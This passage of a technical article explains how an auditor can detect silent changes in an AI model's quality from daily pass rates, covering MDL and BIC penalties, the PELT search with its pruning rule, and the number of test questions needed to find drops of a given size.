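Programs scale the cost differently, so an auditor can easily combine a cost on one scale with a penalty on another. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* describes twice the negative log-likelihood as a common choice. Every gain is then double what it would be with the negative log-likelihood itself, so the penalty has to double too.

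Li and Zhang's MDL has a subtler problem. It uses natural logarithms for the costs but base-2 logarithms for the penalty, which makes the penalty about 44% larger than a consistent code length would be. In the ten-day example, the same mistake would raise the penalty from 4.7 to 6.8 and cancel the gain almost exactly. Li and Zhang don't explain why they mix the units. An auditor who wants the criterion derived above can supply a custom cost and a numerical penalty instead of selecting the package's MDL option.

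### Comparison with AIC, BIC and the modified BIC

Two of the best-known alternatives for setting the change-point penalty are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For each parameter, AIC adds one nat and BIC adds half the natural logarithm of the sample size. A change in one series introduces two parameters, a new pass rate and a position, so its penalty is 2 under AIC and $\ln T$ under BIC. Leaving the position out of the count would wrongly halve both penalties.

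Zhang and Siegmund proposed a modified BIC in 2007 because the usual argument for BIC doesn't suit discrete parameters, such as the positions of changes. They started from a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well two models predict the data after averaging over their unknown parameters. The table gives each criterion's penalty for adding the first change to the ten-day record, where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of outcomes before and after the change.

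| Criterion | Price of the first change | Cuts between days | Cuts between outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | $2$ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| BIC | $\ln T$ | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Modified BIC | $\ln T+\frac12\ln(ab/n)$ | 4.7 | 8.6 |
| MDL | $\ln T+\frac12\ln(ab/n)+\ln 2$ | 5.4 | 9.3 |

AIC sets too low a penalty. A cut at any one boundary gains more than 2 nats by chance about 4.6% of the time, and a year of daily batches has 364 boundaries. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz note that AIC often finds far too many changes in practice.

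MDL has a term for the number of changes that the modified BIC lacks, and they are otherwise the same. For ten changes, that term adds 2.4 nats in total, which is small compared with the penalty for ten positions and ten extra pass rates. An auditor can therefore use the modified BIC. Once the segment cost includes the length term, the modified BIC has the fixed penalty per change that PELT requires.

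The close agreement is reassuring because one criterion comes from coding and the other from Bayesian statistics. But Zhang and Siegmund's derivation assumed Gaussian data. *A robust approach for estimating change-points in the mean* (2014) uses their criterion and leaves open how accurate the approximation is without that assumption, while Li and Zhang extend the criterion to other distributions by an informal argument. For right-or-wrong outcomes, the Bayesian calculation is simple enough to do exactly. If every pass rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the penalty for the second rate in the ten-day record is 2.37 nats, compared with 2.41 from the half-logarithm rule.

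MDL and the modified BIC also share a weakness, which is that they penalise short segments less, because a rate estimated from few outcomes needs fewer digits. In the example, the penalty for a cut after day one is 4.2 nats, half a nat less than for a cut after day five. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show that the modified BIC penalty is close to $\frac32 \ln T$ per change when the changes are spread out, but falls to the ordinary BIC penalty when they are as close together as possible. In their experience, this makes the modified BIC work less well when it is used to choose the positions of the changes as well as their number. Zhang and Siegmund avoided most of the problem by using it only to choose between segmentations that another method had found.

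The simplest protection is a minimum segment length. Sheng and colleagues found in simulations that ten time periods usually gave accurate results. But with daily batches, a ten-day minimum would prevent an auditor from isolating a fault that the provider fixed within a week. An auditor with 50 or more outcomes a day can reasonably choose two or three days instead, since even two days give at least 100 outcomes.

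### What the consistency theorems say

A segmentation method is *consistent* if, as the data grow, its chance of finding the correct number of changes approaches 100% and its estimated positions, as fractions of the record's length, approach the true ones. Consistency proofs show why the penalty should contain a logarithm. In 1988, Yi-Ching Yao proved that BIC is consistent for the number of changes in independent Gaussian data. The key step, as Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz explain, is a limit on how strongly noise can resemble a signal. For a stretch of pure noise, the relevant quantity is the square of its sum divided by $2\sigma^2$ times its length. As the record grows, the largest value over all stretches almost certainly stays below a level only slightly above $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of observations.

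A penalty of $\ln n$ therefore grows fast enough to offset the noise, while AIC's fixed penalty of 2 does not. Any larger penalty also works in Yao's argument, as long as it grows more slowly than $n$, because the gain from a real change grows in proportion to $n$. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz point out that the smallest penalty that works is the most desirable, since it misses the fewest changes. For several series that change together, *Multiple Change Point Analysis* (Ding, Xiang and colleagues, 2016) proves that a penalty like BIC's finds the right number of changes and that one like AIC's does not.

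The MDL penalty depends on the segment lengths, so it needs its own proof of consistency. Davis and Yau (2013) gave one in *Consistency of minimum description length model selection for piecewise stationary time series*. Their proof covers independent observations and several kinds of dependent series, under general conditions on the likelihood. Sheng and colleagues proved a similar result for counts with a fixed maximum, the case closest to daily pass counts.

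Their theorem makes three assumptions that an auditor should check. Every segment must contain at least a fixed share of the record, every change must exceed a minimum size, and the pass rates must stay away from 0% and 100%. A model that passes every question for weeks violates the third assumption. The theorem also gives only a weak guarantee on the dates of changes, because it allows the error, counted in periods, to grow with the length of the record, though more slowly than the square root of that length. For Gaussian data with a known number of changes, Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz cite a stronger result, under which the typical error stays bounded.

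The cost function doesn't always have to match the true distribution. In *Change-points analysis for generalized integer-valued autoregressive model via minimum description length principle*, Sheng and Wang (2023) used a cost based on the Poisson distribution for counts that need not follow it. They could still prove consistency because the Poisson formula estimates average counts correctly even when the counts aren't Poisson.

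*On consistency of minimum description length model selection for piecewise autoregressions* (Davis, Hancock and Yao, 2016) showed that the MDL estimate of the number of changes is consistent when the noise variance is estimated by maximum likelihood, but generally not when it is estimated by the Yule–Walker method, a common alternative for series that depend on their own past. The earlier *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* used Yule–Walker estimates in its MDL experiment. An auditor who segments independent pass-or-fail outcomes avoids this problem, because the segment cost contains no separate noise variance.

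The penalty may also have to be larger for other kinds of change. *Consistency of penalized maximum likelihood estimation for multidimensional change-in-velocity detection* (Do, Do and McKinley, 2026) studies data that follow connected straight lines, which resembles a score that drifts during a gradual rollout. Its proof uses a penalty proportional to $(\ln n)^\gamma$ with $\gamma > 1$, and requires a minimum segment length and a minimum change in slope. An auditor who fits sloping segments can't assume that a proof for constant pass rates still applies.

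All these theorems describe what happens as the data grow without limit, but an auditor's record usually doesn't grow the way most of the proofs assume. In those proofs, each change stays at the same fraction of the record, so new observations must fall between the existing changes. A monitor that runs for another year adds data only at the end, and the provider may make further changes during that year. Asking more questions a day over the same period is closer to what the theorems assume. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz advise taking such results "with a pinch of salt" and treat consistency mainly as a minimum standard for a method. They also warn that default penalties can perform poorly on real data that break the assumptions, and recommend comparing the segmentations from a range of penalties.

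## Running the search with PELT

The ten-day record has nine places for a cut, so there are 2⁹, or 512, ways to segment it, and a computer can score them all. A year of daily batches has 2³⁶⁴ segmentations, a number with 110 digits, so no computer could score them all. PELT finds the best segmentation without scoring each one. It combines an older method, *optimal partitioning*, with a rule for skipping comparisons that can't affect the result.

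### Optimal partitioning

Let $F(s)$ be the lowest penalised cost for the first $s$ days, and suppose the best segmentation of those days has its last cut after day $t$. The cuts before day $t$ must then be the best ones for the first $t$ days, because otherwise swapping in better ones would lower the total. The search therefore only has to choose the last cut:

$$F(s)=\min_{0\le t<s}\big[F(t)+C(t{+}1..s)+\beta\big],\qquad F(0)=-\beta,$$

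where $C(t{+}1..s)$ is the cost of a segment running from day $t+1$ to day $s$, and $\beta$ is the penalty. Choosing $t=0$ means making no cut at all. Setting $F(0)$ to $-\beta$ cancels the penalty on the first segment, so $m$ changes cost $m\beta$ in total.

The program calculates $F(1)$, $F(2)$ and so on, storing the best last cut each time. It then reads the cuts backwards, starting with the last cut for the whole record, then the last cut for the days before that one, and so on. Day $s$ has $s$ candidates to compare, so ten days take 55 comparisons and a year takes 66,795. Each comparison is quick for pass rates, because the number of passes in any segment is the difference between two running totals.

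### The pruning rule

PELT shortens the list of candidates. Suppose there is a constant $K$ such that, for any days $t<s<T$,

$$C(t{+}1..s)+C(s{+}1..T)+K\le C(t{+}1..T).$$

The search can then discard candidate $t$ permanently as soon as it reaches a day $s$ on which

$$F(t)+C(t{+}1..s)+K>F(s).$$

The proof takes one line. For any later day $T$,

$$F(t)+C(t{+}1..T)+\beta\;\ge\;F(t)+C(t{+}1..s)+K+C(s{+}1..T)+\beta\;>\;F(s)+C(s{+}1..T)+\beta .$$

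The left-hand side is the total with the last cut after day $t$, and the right-hand side is the total with the last cut after day $s$. Day $s$ is the better place for the last cut whatever the later data look like. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) notes that the program therefore never has to consider day $t$ again.

For the plain pass-or-fail cost, $K$ is zero. Giving two neighbouring segments separate pass rates can't make the fit worse, because both could still use the single rate that fits them best together. Haynes, Fearnhead and Eckley (2016), in *A computationally efficient nonparametric approach for changepoint detection*, prove this for a cost built from the same entropy formula. With $K=0$, the rule discards a candidate once its total is more than one penalty above the best total. From then on, adding a cut at day $s$ always gives a lower total, even with the extra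 penalty.

The same paper shows why an exact rule matters. An earlier method saved time by screening out unpromising dates before searching. In one simulation with four changes, screening reduced the share of true changes found from 58% to 39%. PELT found 57% without screening in about three seconds, while the original unscreened search took 19 minutes.

### A trace on the ten-day record

The ten daily scores were 41, 40, 42, 39, 41, 33, 34, 32, 35 and 33 out of 50. The trace below uses the plain segment cost and the BIC penalty of 2.3, so that $K$ is zero and the arithmetic is easy to follow.

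| Day $s$ | Candidates for the last cut | $F(s)$ | Best last cut | Candidates dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 23.6 | none | none |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 48.6 | none | none |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 70.7 | none | none |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 97.2 | none | none |
| 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 120.8 | none | none |
| 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 155.2 | after day 5 | 1, 2 |
| 7 | 0, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 186.5 | after day 5 | none |
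| 8 | 0, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 219.3 | after day 5 | 0, 3, 4 |
| 9 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 250.0 | after day 5 | none |
| 10 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 282.0 | after day 5 | not needed |

On day six, the total with no cut is 155.50. With a cut after day five, the total is 120.83 for the first five days, plus 32.05 for day six and 2.30 for the penalty, or 155.18. This is lower, so the search now selects the cut. It then tests the old candidates. Candidate 1 gives 23.57 + 131.73 = 155.30 before its penalty, already above 155.18, so the search drops it. It drops candidate 2 for the same reason, at 155.26.

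By the end of day eight, the evidence is strong enough to drop candidate 0, which stands for no change. On day ten, the best last cut is after day five, and the best segmentation of the first five days has no cuts, so PELT finds a single change. It made 41 comparisons instead of 55.

The search dropped no candidates in the first five days because PELT never drops any until it finds a change. Until then, $F(s)$ is the cost of one long segment. Splitting that segment never makes the fit worse, so every candidate passes the test.

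### Fitting the MDL criterion into PELT

PELT only works with a fixed penalty per change. In the MDL criterion, the $\ln T$ for a change's position is fixed ($T$ is the number of time steps in the record), but the half-logarithms for the pass rates and the $\ln(m+1)$ for the number of changes don't add a fixed amount per change, so they have to be handled separately.

The half-logarithms go into the segment cost, which becomes $C_j+\frac12\ln n_j$. A split can now raise the total cost, because it adds $\frac12\ln\frac{ab}{a+b}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of outcomes in the two parts. In the general form of the rule that Li and Zhang give, $K$ must offset the largest increase that a split could cause. That happens when a cut divides the whole record of $n$ outcomes in half, so

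$$K=-\tfrac12\ln\frac n4 .$$

For the ten-day record this is −2.41. A candidate now has to be 2.41 nats further behind before the search can drop it. PELT drops nothing before the record ends, so it makes all 55 comparisons, and it still picks the cut after day five. With several series, each adds its own $-\frac12\ln\frac n4$ and weakens the pruning further.

The search can use a tighter $K$ when it tests a candidate $t$. If $a$ outcomes have arrived since $t$ and $b$ are still to come, a later split at day $s$ can add at most $\frac12\ln\frac{ab}{a+b}$, so $K$ can be minus that amount for this one test. In the example, the search then drops candidates 1 and 2 on day eight and candidate 8 on day nine.

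Leaving $K$ at zero is a serious mistake with this cost. Suppose the model had passed 35 questions on day six instead of 33. A cut after day five would still gain 6.1 nats, more than its full MDL penalty of 5.4. But a program with $K=0$ would drop candidate 5 on day six, because one fairly good day doesn't improve the fit enough to justify a second pass rate. It would then drop most of the other candidates too and report no change.

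*Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates* (Han and Lee, 2024) is the closest precedent for this combination, applying PELT with an MDL criterion to simulated contests and basketball results. It also puts the half-logarithms in the segment cost and leaves out the term for the number of changes during the search. The algorithm needs two corrections before reuse. Its constant is about 0.9 nats per parameter too high to guarantee an exact result, and the printed line for updating the list keeps only candidates whose total is below the minimum of all the totals, which no candidate can be.

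The remaining term, $\ln(m+1)$, grows more and more slowly as $m$ rises, so its curve lies on or below each of its tangent lines. Suppose the best segmentation under the full criterion has $\hat m$ changes. Replacing the curve with its tangent at $\hat m$ leaves the total for that segmentation unchanged and lowers no other total, so that segmentation is still the best. The tangent adds a fixed $1/(\hat m+1)$ per change, which PELT can handle.

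The auditor doesn't know $\hat m$ in advance. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* suggests guessing one change, running PELT, updating the penalty to match the number of changes found, and repeating until that number stops changing. For the ten-day record, the first run uses a penalty of $\ln 10+\frac12$, or 2.8, and finds one change, matching the initial guess, so the procedure stops.

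This can go wrong in close cases. A first change should add $\ln 2$, or 0.69, but PELT adds only 0.5 when run on the assumption of one change, and 1 when run on the assumption of none. The auditor can guard against this by calculating the full criterion for every segmentation the runs produce, including the one with no cuts. Since the extra amount is always between 0 and 1, solving for every penalty from $\ln T$ to $\ln T+1$ must also find the best segmentation.

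The fixed $\ln T$ treats every date as equally likely to be a change point. *Pi-Change* (2026) shows that the search stays exact, and can still prune, if the penalty varies from date to date. Its penalty is higher for dates that outside information doesn't support. An auditor could use this to favour the dates of known outages, for example, but favouring a provider's announced release dates would be a bad idea because it would make unannounced changes harder to find.

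### How close the search comes to the lowest MDL

The paper that introduced PELT tested the rerunning procedure on autoregressive series, in which each value depends on earlier ones. It used 200 series of each length, from 1,000 to 20,000 observations, with three changes per 1,000 observations. It compared the procedure with Auto-PARM, a program by Davis, Lee and Rodriguez-Yam that minimises MDL with a genetic algorithm. A genetic algorithm keeps a collection of candidate segmentations and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones.

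PELT reached a lower MDL in 91% of the data sets. The average difference grew from about 9 at 1,000 observations to about 900 at 20,000, and PELT needed only two or three runs to converge. For the shortest series, PELT's MDL was on average 1.01 above the exact optimum, which was calculated with a much slower method. The paper attributes this gap to the simple way of updating the penalty.

These results concern how well the search minimises the MDL, and a lower MDL doesn't guarantee more accurate dates. An auditor's problem is also easier than the one in the test, because a pass rate is a single number, while each autoregressive segment could have up to seven coefficients. An auditor with a short record can also check the close cases.

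### Run time

Whether PELT runs in linear time depends on how often changes occur. Once there is strong evidence of a change, PELT drops most of the candidates before it, so the list is roughly as long as the current segment. If a change comes every 100 observations on average, the list stays near that length however long the record gets, and the total work grows in proportion to the record. The linear-time theorem therefore requires the number of changes to grow in proportion to the amount of data.

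Monitoring a model for more years can satisfy that condition, because the provider keeps updating it, but asking more questions a day can't, because that adds only observations. A model with two silent updates in a year has segments months long, and PELT may drop few candidates during them. *DUST* (Runge, Truong and Querné, 2025) reports that PELT dropped no candidates when it searched for shifts in mean and variance in 10,000 simulated observations with no change. In the original simulations, PELT's run time was no longer linear when the number of changes stayed fixed at two, although it was still much faster than optimal partitioning.

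Speed matters little for daily pass rates. In the DUST paper, plain optimal partitioning could segment about 120,000 observations in ten seconds on a laptop, which is roughly 7 billion comparisons. At that speed, a year of daily batches would take about a tenth of a millisecond, and the year's 18,250 individual marks, from 50 questions a day, would take about a quarter of a second.

Batching saves considerable time when the segment cost has no simple formula. Head-to-head votes, for instance, may need an iterative fit for every possible segment. At ten milliseconds per fit, a search without pruning would take about 11 minutes for a year of daily batches and 19 days for 18,250 separate outcomes. The gap would probably be wider in practice, because Li and Zhang point out that for many models the time per fit also grows with segment length.

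### Binary segmentation and functional pruning

*Binary segmentation* is the standard fast alternative to an exact search. It finds the best single cut, keeps it if the gain exceeds the penalty, and then repeats this on each side. This is the one-at-a-time approach that missed the ten-day bad spell in the 60-day example.

The same weakness can appear in real data. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* applied PELT and binary segmentation to the variability of hourly wave heights in the North Atlantic from 2005 to 2012. PELT found 17 changes, which matched the winter storms and summer calms well. Binary segmentation found 6, with none between 2008 and 2012, and forcing it to make 17 cuts didn't fix this. In simulations with only two changes, the two methods were about equally accurate. An auditor would often get the same answer from either, but binary segmentation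 can miss a fault that the provider soon fixes. PELT's exact search is so quick on daily data that there is little reason to take that risk.

*Functional pruning* is exact and drops more candidates than PELT. For each candidate, the program stores a curve showing the total cost at every possible pass rate for the current segment. At each pass rate, a new batch raises all the curves by the same amount. A candidate whose curve isn't the lowest at any pass rate can therefore never become the best, so the program drops it.

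*On Optimal Multiple Changepoint Algorithms for Large Data* (Maidstone, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) proves that its algorithm, FPOP, drops every candidate changepoint that PELT would drop, and does so no later than PELT. The paper also reports that PELT "prunes very rarely". On 4,467 genetic data sets from tumours, FPOP was generally faster than PELT and took about twice as long as binary segmentation.

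DUST replaces the stored curves with a single inequality for each candidate, and it also works for pass-or-fail data. Runge and colleagues estimate that, in ten seconds, FPOP could process about 30 million normally distributed observations in ten equal segments, DUST 42 million and binary segmentation 75 million. They also constructed a series on which no valid pruning rule can drop any candidate, so the two exact methods, FPOP and DUST, do not always run in linear time.

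Functional pruning doesn't work with the MDL segment cost. The half-logarithm of segment length grows more slowly for candidates with longer segments, so a curve that is nowhere the lowest today could become the lowest later. An auditor with millions of separate outcomes could use FPOP or DUST with a fixed penalty instead. With daily batches, it makes more sense to keep the MDL cost and accept PELT's weaker pruning.

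### Minimum segment length

To require at least $L$ days in every segment, the search considers only last cuts that leave at least $L$ days on each side. If candidate $t$ fails the pruning test on day $s$, the program should then keep it until day $s+L$, because dropping it at once could lose the best segmentation. The pruning proof replaces a cut after day $t$ with one after day $s$, and that new cut isn't allowed until day $s+L$.

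*tidychangepoint* (Baumer and Suárez Sierra, 2024) gives an example of why a minimum segment length is useful. It applies PELT to the average annual temperature in central England since 1659, allowing both the mean and the variance to change. PELT placed cuts at 1713 and 1715, and again at 2002 and 2005. Segments of two or three years in a record of more than 350 probably don't reflect changes in climate. More likely, a few similar years happened to have a tiny variance, which gave a very low segment cost.

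### Software

No common package seems to offer the combination described here. The best-known R package for change-point detection, *changepoint*, includes PELT. According to Baumer and Suárez Sierra, it supports the AIC, BIC and modified BIC penalties but not MDL, and it can model normal, Poisson, gamma and exponential data but not pass-or-fail outcomes. An auditor could still use it on daily average scores, with the normal model and the modified BIC in place of MDL.

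The *tidychangepoint* package supports an MDL penalty only with a genetic search, which may miss the best segmentation and can give different answers on different runs. Its version of MDL also penalises later change points more than earlier ones. In a test on 441 months of Australian retail data, the genetic search with default settings was still improving after 1,000 generations. With a better starting point, the search beat that run's final score within 35 generations.

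Li and Zhang's *fastcpd*, also for R, is built on PELT and accepts a custom cost. Its fast mode estimates each segment's cost by updating an earlier fit, so the result is no longer exact. This can be worthwhile for complicated models, but it is unnecessary for a pass rate, whose cost has a simple formula. In Python, the *ruptures* package has a PELT search that also accepts a custom cost. By default it considers only every fifth position, or every fifth date in daily data, so the auditor should set its `jump` option to 1. The search has no setting for $K$, which makes it unsafe with the MDL cost.

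Packages also differ in how they report a change. The *changepoint* package includes the end of the record in its list of cuts, so the temperature example appears to have six changes when it has five. A cut numbered 30 marks the last day of the old segment in *changepoint*, but the first day of the new one in *tidychangepoint*. That one-day difference could easily mislead an auditor trying to match a drop to a provider's maintenance window.

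For daily pass counts, writing the search from scratch is probably simplest. Optimal partitioning without pruning takes about twenty lines of code, works with the MDL cost unchanged, and avoids having to choose $K$. The ten-day record is a good first test. With the half-logarithms in the segment cost and a penalty of $\ln 10$, the program should return one cut after day five and a total of 287.5.

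## How many outcomes are needed to find a shift of a given size

Even an exact search misses a real change if adding a change point improves the fit by less than the penalty. The auditor can calculate in advance how many outcomes are needed to detect a shift of a given size.

### Even odds and 90% power

Suppose the pass rate shifts by $d$ and the record has $N$ outcomes on each side of the change. The Gaussian formula for the gain from a cut works here too, with $p(1-p)$ as the variance of one outcome and $p$ as the average of the two pass rates. The expected gain from the right cut is then about

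$$\frac{N d^2}{4p(1-p)}\ \text{nats}.$$

Because the formula squares $d$, a shift half as large needs at least four times as many outcomes.

The gain has to exceed the MDL penalty, which is $\ln T+\frac12\ln\frac N2$ when there are equally many outcomes before and after the change. This formula leaves out the small term for the number of changes, which would raise the break-even figures below by 5% to 11%. When the expected gain equals the penalty, the auditor has a roughly even chance of finding the change, because noise is as likely to raise the gain as to lower it. The actual chance is slightly better, since the search can also pick a neighbouring date that happens to fit well.

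An auditor will usually want better odds than that. *Power* is the chance of finding a change that is really there. Verzelen, Fromont and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Change-Point Detection and Localization*, measure the strength of a change by its *energy*,

$$E=\frac{d}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{N_1N_2}{N_1+N_2}},$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of outcomes on the two sides and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one outcome. The difference between the two observed averages, scaled the same way, is a normal variable with mean $E$ and standard deviation 1. The gain is half its square. With a price of $\beta$, 90% power therefore requires $E=\sqrt{2\beta}+1.28$, where 1.28 is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable stays below 90% of the time.

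The table gives the number of outcomes needed on each side of the change. "Any position" means a cut can fall after any outcome. "Daily" means a cut can fall only between daily batches, in a 60-day record with the change in the middle.

| Shift | Even chance, any position | Even chance, daily | 90% power, any position | 90% power, daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 770 | 510 | 1,350 | 960 |
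| 80% to 75% | 3,510 | 2,110 | 5,790 | 3,840 |
| 80% to 77% | 10,700 | 6,100 | 17,100 | 10,800 |
| 50 Elo points | 2,330 | 1,440 | 3,900 | 2,630 |
| 20 Elo points | 18,200 | 10,100 | 28,700 | 17,900 |

Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 90% takes 1.6 to 1.9 times as many outcomes. A fall from 80% to 77% requires about 200 questions a day for a 50% chance of detection and 360 a day for a 90% chance.

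The last two rows are for head-to-head votes, in which people pick the better of two models' answers. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. A model that starts level with its opponent and gains 50 points wins 57.1% of the votes that aren't ties, while one that gains 20 points wins 52.9%. Finding such small changes takes many votes, partly because outcomes are noisiest when the win rate is near 50%.

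The table assumes fresh questions every day. With a fixed set of questions whose variance is 41% of the binomial variance, as in the earlier 100-question example, finding the fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,300 outcomes on each side of the change, instead of 6,100, for a 50% chance of detection, and about 4,300 for a 90% chance.

If the record before the change is very long, its pass rate is known almost exactly, and the new segment needs only about half as many outcomes as each side would need if the change fell in the middle of the record. For example, in a 60-day record with 100 questions a day, a fall from 80% to 70% that lasts to the end of the record reaches break-even after about 256 outcomes, so three daily batches are enough.

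### How closely the auditor can date a change

Suppose the estimated cut misses the true change by $k$ outcomes. On average, this worsens the fit by $kd^2/(2p(1-p))$ nats, but noise in those $k$ outcomes moves the fit by about $d\sqrt{k/(p(1-p))}$ in either direction. The noise is the larger of the two until $k$ reaches about $4p(1-p)/d^2$. The localisation error, the distance between the estimated and true change-points, is therefore of order

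$$\frac{p(1-p)}{d^2}\ \text{outcomes}.$$

When the shift is small and there are many outcomes on both sides of it, half of all errors are smaller than about 1.5 times this amount, and 95% are smaller than 11 times this amount. For a fall from 80% to 70%, half the errors are under 28 outcomes and 95% are under about 210. At 100 questions a day, the auditor will usually date the shift to within a day and nearly always to within about two. A fall from 80% to 77% is much harder to date. Half the errors are under 280 outcomes and 95% are under about 2,100, so even at 360 questions a day, the date could be nearly six days out.

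The length of the record doesn't appear in the formula, so another month of data barely improves the estimated date of a change. Doubling the number of questions asked each day halves the error in days. Verzelen and colleagues prove that no method can reduce the typical error below the order of $1/d^2$, and that penalised least squares achieves this order once a change is strong enough to detect. If the auditor needs every date in a record to be accurate, the largest error matters, and it also grows with the logarithm of the number of changes.

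Simulations with PELT show larger errors for weaker changes too. *Pi-Change* simulated week-long activity-tracker recordings and looked for the times when people fell asleep and woke up. PELT's average error was 5.3 minutes when day and night activity differed sharply. When they differed little, the average was 13.2 minutes, and one error in ten was over half an hour. These averages understate PELT's error because they exclude changes with no estimate within 90 minutes. When day and night activity differed little, PELT missed an average of 1.7 of the 13 changes in each recording.

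### Short-lived changes

A fault that the provider soon fixes is harder to find than a lasting one because it requires two change points, each of which adds a penalty. With 100 questions a day in a 60-day record, a temporary fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% in the middle of the record must last about six days before the improvement in fit equals the added penalty. This is twice as long as for a fall that continues to the end of the record.

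Some real changes are both brief and small. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction to keep replies short, which the company added to its coding tool's system prompt on 16 April 2026. Weeks of testing had found no problem, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. If the drop took a pass rate from 80% to 77% for four days, an auditor would need about 1,750 fresh questions a day for an even chance of finding it in a 60-day record. In a year-long record, where the penalty for each cut is larger, the auditor would need about 2,100 a day.

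The same post describes a longer-lasting change, in which Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort on 4 March and reversed this on 7 April after users complained. Five weeks is long enough for a modest test to find a drop of several points. But the auditor would have had to test the coding tool itself, because neither change affected Anthropic's API.

### Partial rollouts

If a change affects only a fraction $f$ of requests, the average pass rate shifts by $fd$ instead of $d$, so the auditor needs about $1/f^2$ times as much data. Chauvin and colleagues mention a 2025 fault at Anthropic that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at its peak. At that fraction, the auditor would need about 39 times as much data.

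The penalty also rises with the size of the record, so the real factor can be higher. Suppose that a fault lowers the pass rate from 80% to 70% on the requests it reaches. If it reaches 16% of requests, the average pass rate falls only to 78.4%. In a 60-day record, the break-even point is then about 22,500 outcomes a side, 44 times the 510 needed for a fault that reaches every request. That is 750 questions a day instead of 17.

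This calculation assumes that each of the auditor's requests has the same 16% chance of hitting the fault. If the provider keeps sending each customer to the same servers, one account's outcomes might show the full 10-point drop while another's show no change. An auditor with several accounts should therefore keep each account's outcomes in a separate series, at least until the accounts clearly behave alike.

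Some faults appear only when people use the model in a certain way, and adding questions to a test that doesn't use it that way won't reveal them. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug in Anthropic's coding tool made the model lose its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A test made up of single, unrelated questions would never have triggered it.

A gradual rollout that eventually reaches everyone is less of a problem. The days when only a few requests go to the new version add little evidence, but evidence of the full shift builds up as usual afterwards. The main drawback is that the estimated date of the change is less certain.

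### Theoretical limits

Some of these sample sizes are large, and a better method might need fewer outcomes. Verzelen and colleagues start from the easiest case, in which the auditor knows when the change would have happened and only has to test whether it did. No test with the same false-alarm rate can beat comparing the averages before and after that date. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, this comparison needs an energy of 3.24. For a fall from 80% to 77%, that is about 3,900 outcomes on each side of that date, compared with 10,800 for the daily MDL search. Not knowing the date or the number of changes therefore multiplies the number of outcomes needed by at most 2.8.

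If users start complaining on a particular day, the auditor can test that date alone, which takes almost two-thirds less data than searching all dates. The date has to come from outside the stream, because picking the most suspicious-looking day from a chart amounts to searching all of them.

When the date of a change is unknown, the detection limit depends on where the change is. If a single change is well away from the ends of a long record, the energy needed to detect it stays constant as the record grows. If the change could be anywhere, the energy needed grows very slowly, as $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$ for $n$ outcomes. A temporary change lasting $r$ outcomes is harder to detect, since no test can find it reliably unless $d\sqrt r/\sigma$ is at least about $\sqrt{2\ln(n/r)}$.

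*Univariate Mean Change Point Detection* (Wang, Yu and Rinaldo, 2018) gives a limit on the ratio $d\sqrt L/\sigma$ for records with any number of changes, where $d$ is the smallest shift and $L$ is the length of the shortest segment. If the ratio is below $\sqrt{\ln n}$, no method can be sure of locating every change. If it is somewhat above, penalised least squares finds the right number of changes with high probability, and dates each one to within a constant times $\sigma^2\ln n/d^2$ outcomes of the true change. PELT with a Gaussian cost and a penalty proportional to $\ln n$ is a method of this kind.

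At break-even, the ratio for a fall from 80% to 77% with cuts at any position is 7.5, while the limit is 3.2. The MDL search therefore uses almost six times as much data as the limit suggests. This comparison is unfair to the search because Wang and colleagues derived the limit from very short spells hidden in a long record, and even the best method fails below that limit. Their guarantee of success applies only above "a sufficiently large absolute constant", which they don't calculate, so an auditor can't use the guarantee to plan a sample size.

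Davis and Walther (2026), in *An Optimal False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedure for Changepoint Detection*, argue that the constant in the threshold matters more than the rate at which the threshold grows. Using $\sqrt{3\ln n}$ where $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ would be enough amounts to treating a record of $n$ outcomes as if it had $n^{3/2}$. For 10,000 outcomes, the threshold would guard against as many chance patterns as a million outcomes would produce.

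Their own method reduces the data needed by allowing a small share of the changes it reports to be false. According to their theory, it can detect weaker changes than methods designed to avoid any false change, but only if the number of changes is larger than the distance from a change to its nearest neighbour, counted in scores. A year of daily scores with six updates two months apart has about 60 scores between neighbouring changes, far more than the number of changes, so the method is unlikely to help an auditor.

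Verzelen and colleagues' optimal penalty favours well-spaced cuts, whereas the MDL penalty is lower for short segments, so MDL probably requires more evidence than necessary to detect a lasting change in the middle of a record. They also show that large changes are not much harder to find when the record also contains many changes too small to detect. This is encouraging for an auditor whose provider makes frequent minor adjustments, although they proved it only for their own penalty, not for MDL.

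### What a modest daily test can find

The next table gives, in percentage points, the smallest drop from 80% that an auditor could find in a 60-day record with the change in the middle. The fixed-set columns again assume 41% of the binomial variance.

| Questions a day | Fresh questions, even chance | Fresh questions, 90% power | Fixed set, even chance | Fixed set, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
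| 50 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 500 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 2,400 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

An auditor who asks 100 questions a day can expect to find a lasting drop of 6 points or more, which a badly broken system prompt or a switch to a much weaker model might cause. Using a fixed set of questions makes a lasting 4-point drop detectable. Even then, the effect of the instruction that Anthropic removed after four days would have been too small and too brief to detect.

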